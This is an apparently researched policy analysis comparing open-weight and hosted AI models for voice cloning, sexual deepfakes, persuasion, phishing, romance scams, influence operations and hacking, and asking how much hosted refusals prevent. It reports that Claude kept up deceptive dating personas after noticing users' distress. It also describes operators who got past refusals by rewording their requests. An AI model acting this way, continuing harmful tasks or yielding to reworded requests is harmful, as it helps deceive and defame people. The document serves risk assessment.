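Anyone can download an open-weight speech model, but it is harder to tell how close these models come to commercial services than it is for image models. A useful test would play listeners clones of the same speaker from both kinds of model and ask which they took for the real person. Error rates, which measure how often a transcription program mishears the generated words, are easier to collect, but they show only how clear the speech is, not how much it sounds like the target. A harasser may also get by with a worse clone than a reviewer would accept, since many faults are hard to hear in a short clip over a poor phone connection.

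The comparison matters less than it might, because several commercial services hardly check whose voices their customers are cloning. In March 2025 the nonprofit Consumer Reports tested six services by cloning existing audio of one of its employees. It concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of them (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning. These four only required customers to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

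The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had somewhat better checks. Descript asked for a recorded statement of consent, but Consumer Reports found that users could easily get around it. A news report by Claburn adds that Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify let people open an account with just a name and an email address, which would make it harder to trace anyone who misused the service.

If a strict voice-cloning service turned someone away in March 2025, that person could have used one of the four lax ones and still gotten commercial quality. One company's consent check therefore did little to reduce the total harm, however good open-weight models were. The companies may have tightened their checks since then. If all of them required proof of consent that was hard to fake, open-weight models would become the best alternative, and the checks would limit abusers to the quality those models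 offered.

### Grok on X

The evidence on tools mostly supports the view that refusals are pointless. The best evidence that they matter comes from X, the social network where Grok replies publicly to users' posts. xAI added image editing to Grok in December 2025. On 31 December, according to The Decoder, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users quickly found that they could get Grok to undress or sexualize women and children in real photographs.

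The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, estimated that Grok then made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. It sampled 20,000 of Grok's 4.6 million images and sorted them with the help of AI. According to figures in The Decoder, 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) were sexualized and 101 (0.5%) probably showed children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, those 101 images suggest about 23,000 images of children, but with so few in the sample, chance alone could put the true number anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

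The estimate's main weakness is that CCDH did not look at the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with people Grok invented. *Millions of Sexualized Images on X in Days, New Estimates Suggest* (2026) reports a more conservative New York Times estimate of 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. This is 200,000 a day, compared with about 273,000 a day in CCDH's estimate.

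Either rate is far higher than the roughly 590 items a day that Cui and colleagues found on the 4chan board they studied. Even if only one in a hundred of the images in CCDH's estimate showed a real person who had not consented, Grok would have made about 2,700 such images a day, more than four times the board's count. The comparison is rough, because the board is only one outlet for open-weight tools, much of their output never becomes public, and many of Grok's images were probably milder. But the tools behind the board had been available for years, and a feature on a popular service apparently overtook the board's output within days.

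The aftermath of the restrictions is less clear. xAI limited image editing to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), and about five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. The increase slowed after the first restriction but did not stop, according to the report on the New York Times estimate.

In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) measured how often Grok still made sexualized images of real people. They repeatedly sampled its public replies between 19 February and 27 March and analyzed 50,041 conversations in which it had made an image. An open-weight model flagged 2,643 of these as likely containing sexualized images of real people, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations analyzed. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Without those cases,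 the share is 2.94%.

The difference between 65% and 3% doesn't measure the effect of the restrictions, because the two studies counted different things. CCDH counted every sexualized image, including those of invented people, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where a user asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok complied. Their sample also can't show how many such images Grok was making in total. The restrictions may have prevented many of these images, but a reliable figure would require a count made the same way before and after. Some requests still got past the safeguards throughout the five weeks of the later study, and on one day these cases made up more than 6% of the image conversations.

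The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. Of these users, 669 appeared only once, accounting for about 44% of the cases. Some of them probably made other requests that the sample missed, but many may have been casual users who would not install an image model or pay an unfamiliar website to do the same thing. The nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases. They might well switch to another tool if X banned them, but X could at least stop them from using Grok to post the results publicly.

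Public posting is a large part of the harm. Fontana and colleagues point out that an abuser previously had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, make the image in private and then publish it somewhere. On X, one public request to Grok does all of this, sometimes in reply to the target's own post. An open-weight model may produce an equally convincing image, but the user still has to find an audience for it, so even the best alternative to Grok is much less useful to a casual user.

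Anyone willing to take some trouble can make sexual deepfakes of adults without a mass-market service, but such a service can still multiply the harm by making them easy to produce. A refusal that holds on such a service therefore prevents many images, even if it stops few determined abusers. The same is true of sexual images of children. CCDH's estimate of 23,000 such images in 11 days is nearly three times the number of AI-generated items that IWF assessed as child sexual abuse in all of 2025, although IWF applies a stricter legal test and sees only part of what exists.

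Governments can also pressure the owner of a hosted service. According to The Decoder, X expanded its restrictions after authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States took action. The European Commission also opened a formal investigation. Forums are harder to influence. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums used for making sexual deepfakes, which found that a new US law against such deepfakes had not reduced activity there.

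## Scams, phishing and influence campaigns

Scammers and propagandists need large amounts of fluent text, and often someone to keep a conversation going. They need little expert knowledge, so open-weight models should be good substitutes for hosted ones here too. But scams and propaganda work only if people believe them, so a more convincing model could do more harm. Several experiments have measured how convincing models are, although few included open-weight ones.

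### Political persuasion

The most useful comparison is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants then rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of people who had not had such a conversation.

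A small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, moved opinions by about 6 points. After the researchers used a method to make it more persuasive, it moved them by about 9 points, at least as much as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hackenburg says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that fine-tuning can make very small, widely available models as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

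In the experiment, fine-tuning the open-weight models on about 9,000 persuasive conversations made no significant difference. The improvement came from a second model, which scored 12 candidate replies at each turn and picked the one it rated most persuasive. That model was a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the small open-weight model relied on a hosted model to match the persuasiveness of hosted models. A propagandist could try to train an open-weight model to score replies, but would need data like the researchers' 56,283 conversations, in which participants reported how their opinions changed.

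The study also included a more persuasive hosted model than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the last experiment, that version moved opinions by 8.6 points, while a March 2025 version moved them by 11.8. If C is 11.8 and A is 9, even a perfect safeguard on the best hosted model would remove less than 3 points. Model size explains little of this lead. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training compute adds about 1.6 points. That is less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably about the same size and differed in their later training.

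Newer studies have tested only hosted models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted at most a minute, so the chatbots probably had more time to persuade people. Even the least persuasive model, Grok 4, beat the video. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which draws on 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, found that hosted models were more persuasive than expert humans, including professional political canvassers. Neither study shows whether hosted models have pulled further ahead since Hackenburg's experiments or newer open-weight models have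 closed the gap.

In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbots agreed to do the persuading in every conversation, a less prominent result that matters more for judging safeguards. It makes p equal to 1 in the earlier formula, so the safeguards removed nothing, however large the hosted models' lead was. The researchers had asked for ordinary political advocacy, and a provider that refused it would turn away many lawful campaigns.

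All these effects were measured in people who had agreed to take part in a study. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, but they doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

### Single phishing emails

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving away passwords. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to the recipient. This used to take so much work that criminals saved it for valuable targets.

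Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, compared four kinds of email on 101 people. In the control group, 12% clicked, compared with 54% when human experts wrote the email, 54% when AI did everything and 56% when a person helped the AI. With only about 25 people in each group, chance could shift either of the 54% figures by nearly 20 points. But *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study of 9,000 people at a university in which AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the university also worked as well as ones by communications professionals.

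AI also makes it cheap to personalize phishing messages. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, built a system that used a person's email address to find personal information about them and write a tailored message, then tested it on 7,700 people. According to a summary by the security-training company Phishing Tackle, the tailored messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each.

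Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) compared open-weight and hosted models in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*. They gave five models public Instagram posts from 200 people and collected 17,916 phishing emails, which they did not send. Other models then judged the emails on eight measures, including persuasiveness and personalization. On a sample of 150 emails, these judgements matched those of human reviewers almost 98% of the time. The table gives the share of emails that passed on three of the measures, with real phishing emails for comparison.

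| Source of the emails | Persuasive | Personalized | Credible sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (hosted) | 99.7% | 92.4% | 87.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (hosted) | 98.6% | 87.5% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (hosted) | 97.5% | 89.6% | 79.9% |
| Gemma 7B (open-weight) | 96.3% | 85.2% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (open-weight) | 78.5% | 75.3% | 57.3% |
| Real phishing emails | 32.7% | 8.6% | 15.4% |

The open-weight models were clearly worse at inventing a believable sender, and Llama 3.3 was also less persuasive. Both still did far better than the real emails, and Gemma 7B, a very small model, was almost as persuasive as the hosted models. The sender's name is also one of the easiest things for a criminal to fix by hand.

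In a separate test, 70 people rated either AI-written or real phishing emails for suspiciousness on a five-point scale. The AI-written emails averaged 2.75 and the real ones 4.44. Fourteen of the 35 AI-written emails came from the two open-weight models, but Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues pooled the ratings across models, so the results don't show which model's emails seemed least suspicious.

Information about the target may matter more than the choice of model. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write emails to 180 American workers using four levels of detail about their jobs. With each extra level, the odds that a worker would say they'd click rose by 28%, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The workers knew that the emails were simulated phishing, so their answers are weak evidence of how often they would click in a real inbox. A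 better model can't compensate for wrong information about someone's coworkers, though it might detect a detail that doesn't fit.

Open-weight models can now replace hosted models almost fully for writing single messages. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tested old models. GPT-4 could already write convincing phishing emails, and open-weight models overtook it on general benchmarks long ago.

### Conversations that last for days

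Some scams, such as romance baiting, require the scammer to win a victim's affection over a long period before asking for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an industry that relies on trafficked or coerced workers, who each manage dozens of conversations at once.

The study tested whether AI could replace them. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners they believed to be human, though one was an AI agent. They trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human partner. Those percentages represent roughly ten people and four people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The study is still fairly good evidence that AI can sustain such a conversation for a week.

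Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a China-based studio that did this on a far larger scale, through more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human (case GTG-15001). Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in these conversations, an average of at most about 94 per person contacted. Users paid to keep chatting once they had used up an allowance.

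The studio used other companies' models for narrower tasks. One small model suggested replies for human gig workers, rated how attractive faces were, and screened photos and voice recordings. An image-editing model made profile pictures. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to the gig workers, who handled tasks Claude could not do, such as live video calls.

The studio could have used an open-weight model for the conversations, but it chose Claude, which it had to get through resellers because Anthropic doesn't offer it in China. This suggests the studio thought Claude was better at the conversations, which earned the money. Price or convenience could also explain the choice, since resellers may sell access cheaply and running a large model for thousands of simultaneous chats takes a lot of hardware.

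None of these sources compares open-weight and hosted models over conversations of several days, so any judgement has to be indirect. Whatever model the romance study used is at least a year old. Open-weight models now generally lag hosted ones by less than that, so the best of them can probably do as well as that model did. A current hosted model may still be better at keeping a persona consistent over hundreds of messages, which would help a scammer but probably isn't necessary.

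### Running a whole operation

The clearest field case of an open-weight model in an influence campaign is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) identified two uncensored versions of Llama-3-8B that CopyCop was probably running on its own machines to write articles. Llama-3-8B is a slightly older version of the model that moved opinions by 6 points in Hackenburg's experiments. It was more than a year old and far behind the best hosted models when the report came out in September 2025.

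An open-weight model was apparently good enough for CopyCop. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* describes an operation that also uses deepfakes, long dossiers meant to embarrass politicians and fake interviews with supposed whistleblowers. Social media influencers and other Russian networks then spread the material. CopyCop began running its own models and made a few other additions, but otherwise its methods improved only marginally. The open-weight model let CopyCop keep operating without a hosted provider, but there is little sign that it made the campaign more effective.

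One influence operation in Anthropic's report did similar work with Claude. Anthropic traced it to a French digital advertising agency that seemed to change its politics to suit its clients. The operation ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, some original and others slanted rewrites of real journalism. About 70 matching accounts on X promoted the sites, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on their posts.

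Most of the articles drew little visible response from real people. Anthropic says the same of most of the influence content it found, and says the operations that reached the most real people were those whose content state media broadcast. The response was low partly because Anthropic banned some operations before they could build a following. But if what the operations lack is readers, a better writing model won't help them much, and an operation that loses access to Claude would lose little by writing its articles with an open-weight model.

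Hosted models are probably more useful for building an operation's software. The dating-app studio used Claude to build its apps as well as to talk to users. Another group, which Anthropic linked to a Turkish technology company, used Claude to build a system for targeting Malaysian voters, with tools for managing about a thousand fake accounts. This software work is long and complicated, so hosted models' lead on long tasks matters more here than results on persuasion tests. An operator with an open-weight model would probably need more time or more skilled staff. Once the software is built, though, it can run on a different model.

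Open-weight models are close enough to hosted ones to write the text for an operation, but probably not to build the rest of it. The second claim is based on general benchmarks and a few cases, because none of the experiments had people set up a whole campaign with each kind of model.

### Why refusals catch so little

A model's refusal depends on signs of harm in the conversation, but what makes a scam or influence campaign harmful is often outside it. A friendly message from a dating profile is harmful because the recipient is paying to continue the exchange and thinks a person wrote the message. An article about a mining deal may be unremarkable until it appears under invented names on several sites falsely presented as independent.

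GTG-15001 is the best example. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like instructions for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no exchange revealed the payments or the deception. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some in which users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued. A better-trained model might have refused in those few cases, but not in the many that contained no sign of harm.

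Refusals work better when a request states its purpose, but users can often reword the request. GPT-4 and other hosted models usually blocked explicit requests for phishing emails, but Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues reliably got the emails by making the requests look innocent. Claude refused to help a pro-Russian operation in the Central African Republic name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led security forces to act against them. The operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified one document as political defamation, and the operator negotiated milder wording. These refusals may have softened the material, but they didn't stop either operation.

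A provider that refused more broadly would have to turn away legitimate users such as companion apps, marketing agencies and news editors, whose requests look much like malicious ones. This would add very little protection, because open-weight models can already write the individual messages.

### What a host can still do

The provider of a hosted model can compare requests across conversations and accounts. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in rotation to make fake political news, with software that requested the same batch each time: 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Any one of those requests could pass for creative writing, but it is much harder to find an innocent explanation for hundreds of identical batches from linked accounts.

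Anthropic can also combine what it sees with outside evidence. It connected the French agency's 70 sites to a single Claude account partly because they all ran on the same infrastructure. On one day in September 2025, the sites had published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. An AI provider may find a campaign while someone is still planning and writing it, whereas a social network usually sees it only after the posts are circulating.

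A provider that identifies an operation can ban its accounts and warn other companies. Anthropic says it banned the accounts behind the dating apps and notified the other AI companies whose models the studio was using. It also gave Apple and Google details of how the apps had avoided detection in their app stores. After OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's platform, Anthropic found an operation that wrote Kenyan political posts in batches of 50.

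These measures have limits. The dating-app studio got throwaway accounts through resellers, so the effect of banning some of them was partly that it had to buy more. It is unclear from Anthropic's description whether the apps closed or moved to another model. At least 25,000 people had already talked to the personas by the time Anthropic made its count.

A ban can still cost an operator money and slow it down, and a warning can prompt action by companies that control something a scam can't easily replace, such as a place in an app store. But no AI provider had a CopyCop account to ban or a record of what the network was writing. Recorded Future had to investigate from the outside, and only the companies that hosted the campaign's websites or carried its posts could interrupt it.

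## Hacking, from malware scripts to autonomous network attacks

Hacking ranges from short scripts that copy files off one computer to attacks that spread through a company's whole network. Code either works or fails, so a slightly better model can turn a failed attack into a successful one. Hosted models' lead over open-weight models should therefore matter more as the work gets harder.

Researchers have compared open-weight and hosted models more directly on hacking than on most other kinds of misuse, because they can give both kinds of model the same practice targets and count how many each breaks into. Most of these tests involve vulnerabilities (flaws that weaken a program's security) and exploits (programs that take advantage of those flaws).

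### Scripts and simple malware

Open-weight models were already good enough for simple malware in 2025. That July, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, described LameHug, malware that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. On a victim's computer, LameHug prompted Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write commands for collecting information and documents. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence.

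A month later the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to write its scripts. PromptLock turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, and ESET had not seen anyone use it in an attack. Only LameHug is evidence of real misuse. The hackers behind it chose a medium-sized open-weight model that was about eight months old, even though much stronger hosted models were available.

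LameHug's operators still depended on a host, because the program sent its requests to a copy of Qwen on Hugging Face's servers, where someone could in principle have noticed and blocked them. PromptLock used a privately run copy of gpt-oss-20b, which is small enough to run on a good home computer.

A hosted model's refusal therefore does very little to stop someone who wants a short malicious script. Criminals have also sold ready-made malware for decades, so that person would have alternatives even without AI.

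Open-weight models are probably worse than the best hosted models at writing larger malicious programs. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes a private test in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 78.0% for GPT-5.5 and 80.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. None of those tools was malware, but writing a large malicious program takes much the same skills.

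### Expert tasks with a clear goal

For its July 2026 comparison, AISI used 70 self-contained tasks, including finding flaws, working out what a compiled program does and breaking weak cryptography. It considered 18 suitable for technical people with little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years in the field, 19 for those with three to ten years and 8 for those with more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt.

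GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best hosted models from four months earlier. This was true at all four difficulty levels, although the top level had only eight tasks, so a modest difference there would be hard to see. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. The difference was larger between DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28, and Opus 4.5, at $12.50. None of these sums would deter a serious attacker from a single break-in, but someone trying thousands of targets could well prefer a slightly weaker model at a forty-fifth of the price.

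These are the developers' advertised prices for using the models over the internet. Running GLM-5.2 privately takes powerful hardware. It has about 750 billion parameters, so its weights would fill roughly 750 gigabytes of memory even in the compressed form that CAISI tested.

Two other evaluations broadly agree with AISI's. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to Opus 4.6's. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, places the model in the same range as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but describes it as less reliable.

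Open-weight models improved quickly at hacking during 2025. On Cybench, a collection of practice hacking challenges, CAISI gave DeepSeek-R1, from January, a score of 16.7%. OpenAI's gpt-oss, from August, got 49.5%, slightly more than Claude Opus 4's 46.9% but less than GPT-5's 73.5%.

Open-weight models can now probably do any task of this kind that a hosted model from early 2026 could do reliably, and for less money. Hosted models' refusals protect only against the harder tasks that newer models have since learned to do.

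### Turning a flaw into a working exploit

Exploits for a modern web browser are much harder to write, because browsers have several layers of protection. ExploitBench, a public test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far models get in exploiting 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each vulnerability, the model receives a affected version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can.

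The test has 16 milestones for each vulnerability. The easier ones include crashing the program, and the most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. A model's score is the share of all milestones it reaches.

CAISI tested models on ExploitBench and 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. It ran the hosted models without their external filters.

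| Model | Capture-the-flag challenges solved | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 39.3% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (hosted) | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (hosted) | 70.5% | 40.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (hosted) | 65.6% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 solved 60% as many of the challenges as Mythos Preview, but scored 37% as high on ExploitBench. Hosted models' lead was wider on the harder work.

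Two weeks later, the British and American institutes published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a few days before its weights were due to be released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 an ExploitBench score of 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The joint assessment puts GLM-5.2 at 24% rather than 21.4%, probably because the runs or set-ups differed, but the difference is small compared with hosted models' lead.

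Kimi K3's 32% score overstates how useful it was to an attacker. It achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading hosted models did so on an average of 20. Its points came from lesser milestones, many of which are of little use to an attacker who can't complete the exploit. Zero successes on 41 vulnerabilities is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

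If help in the earlier formula is measured as the chance of achieving arbitrary code execution, C was about 49% and A was zero among the open-weight models tested. A safeguard that attackers got past one time in five would have cut that chance by 0.8 × 49 = 39 percentage points. The attackers it stopped would have had no open-weight model to fall back on, though they could still have hired an expert or bought an exploit.

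This gap soon narrowed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. Among the models Zhipu tested on ExploitBench, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher. By late October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits from Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. Hosted models may therefore no longer be the only ones capable of arbitrary code execution in a browser, although a flaw is easier to exploit when a published fix reveals it.

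Hosted models have kept improving too. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the benchmark cannot show any further lead.

Hosted safeguards may also have helped keep Kimi K3 behind. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's classifiers would have kept advanced hacking out of any answers Moonshot collected from Claude. Kimi K3 could then have learned ordinary programming from Claude without learning to write exploits. If this is right, hosted safeguards reduce A as well as p, a benefit the formula leaves out.

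This hypothesis fits the large gap on ExploitBench, but Kimi K3 could have been weak at exploits for other reasons. Even if it's right, hosted models' refusals offer little lasting protection. A developer that trains its model through practice, as Zhipu did, doesn't need a hosted model's answers, because the practice target shows whether an exploit works.

### Attacking a whole network

An attack on a company involves many smaller tasks, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. AISI tests how models handle this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

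The table combines results from AISI's April evaluation of Mythos Preview and the joint assessment of Kimi K3. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per run.

| Model | Released | Average progress (of 32 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (hosted) | February 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (hosted) | April 2026 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 |
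| Leading US models in the Kimi K3 assessment (hosted) | up to July 2026 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 got slightly further than Opus 4.6, which was about five months older, but it was 11.5 steps behind the leading hosted models because they had improved so much in those five months. A lag of a few months can mean a small or very large difference in ability, depending on how quickly hosted models have been improving.

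Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten runs. Kimi K3 finished once in ten, while the two best hosted models finished six and seven times. With so few runs, chance could easily explain the difference between one finish and three. But UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's single finish that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, given initial access. A criminal willing to extort any company can accept failing nine times in ten, but an attacker with one particular target can't, because each failed attempt may alert the defenders.

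GLM-5.2 also struggled to sustain a long attack. Irregular found that it had technical depth on single tasks but solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. It often finished the first stage and then failed to build on it. It didn't solve anything on FrontierCyber either, an open-ended test that involves finding new flaws in real software and hardware.

GPT-6 Astra, a newer hosted model, did far better on the same two tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives it an average success rate of 59% on CyScenarioBench, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On FrontierCyber it solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" category.

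Open-weight models have since passed a higher threshold. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, with its weights following in November, performed about as well as Mythos 5, a hosted model from June, on all three.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed all 23 steps of the easiest of the three ranges in three of ten runs, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. That range represents a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and other basic protections. In the next range, the models started from outside the network with no login details. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished it once in ten runs. Mythos 5 never finished, although its average performance was similar.

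Each successful Kimi K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. An attacker would also have to pay for failed runs, so at three successes in ten, each success would cost about $140 if failed runs cost the same. Failed runs may well have cost more, since AISI let each run continue for up to 200 million tokens. Even so, the cost is tiny compared with what a ransomware gang would demand from a company.

An open-weight model is therefore now about as useful as the best hosted model of June 2026 for attacking small company networks with basic protections. Newer hosted models may succeed more often, but many criminals need only one success in several attempts.

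Reports of real attacks suggest that many organizations are easier targets than these ranges. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers use software that security professionals built to test defenses, which lets an AI model control other hacking tools. One version was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

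The agency attributes the falling cost of these attacks largely to such software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This is some of the best evidence that open-weight models contribute to real intrusions, but it doesn't show how much they contribute. The resellers may be selling access to hosted models, and attackers have used Claude, a hosted model, to carry out real intrusions.

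The weaknesses that the NCSC saw attackers use were all already known, and it says that following standard security advice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. These attacks don't require a very capable model, and open-weight models have been capable enough for some time. Refusals by the best hosted model therefore do little to protect an unpatched server that much weaker models can break into.

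### Networks with no planted way in

The third range on which AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, called Zero Energy, was much harder. It represents a company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. Nobody deliberately left a way in, so a model has to find one. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 each failed in all 12 attempts.

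OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Astra models received only an objective and reached it by doing original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

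The simulated network was weaker than a well-run real one. It had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watching for intruders. Its software lacked the latest updates, and AISI had to switch off one important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. A set-up error let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. Real companies mostly use cloud services, which the simulation didn't include. They also have careless employees and forgotten old systems, which would make an attacker's job easier.

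Even so, the models differ greatly. At the time of these tests, no open-weight model had shown that it could break into a reasonably secure network with no planted weakness, while two hosted models could do it reliably for a few hundred dollars. Hosted safeguards currently withhold the most help with attacks of this kind. If OpenAI's safeguards hold, even skilled attackers have no equal substitute, though they may still manage such attacks more slowly by hand. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to reach this level during 2027.

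### How far behind open-weight models are

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a cyber lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cyber index. A week later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reached Mythos 5's level on AISI's ranges about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out. The lag is about five months if measured to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

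These estimates don't really conflict, because they cover different models and different skills. AISI's July estimate also varied by test, from four months on single tasks to almost seven on ranges. AISI treated the range result as weaker evidence because there were fewer ranges than single tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

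AI's cyber abilities have been growing so quickly that even the shorter lags between open-weight and hosted models matter. AISI measures the tasks that models can complete on their own by how long a human expert would need for them. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, hosted models with a four-month lead can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as open-weight models can, or 2.4 to 2.8 times as long with a lead of six to seven months. Mozilla's estimate for tasks in general was 1.74 times.

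The true difference may have been larger in the spring and summer of 2026, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 improved faster than the earlier trend. AISI warned in July that it could not tell from its results whether open-weight models would make the same jump. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since made that jump on the new ranges, but AISI did not test it on exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been furthest behind.

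### What a human attacker would add

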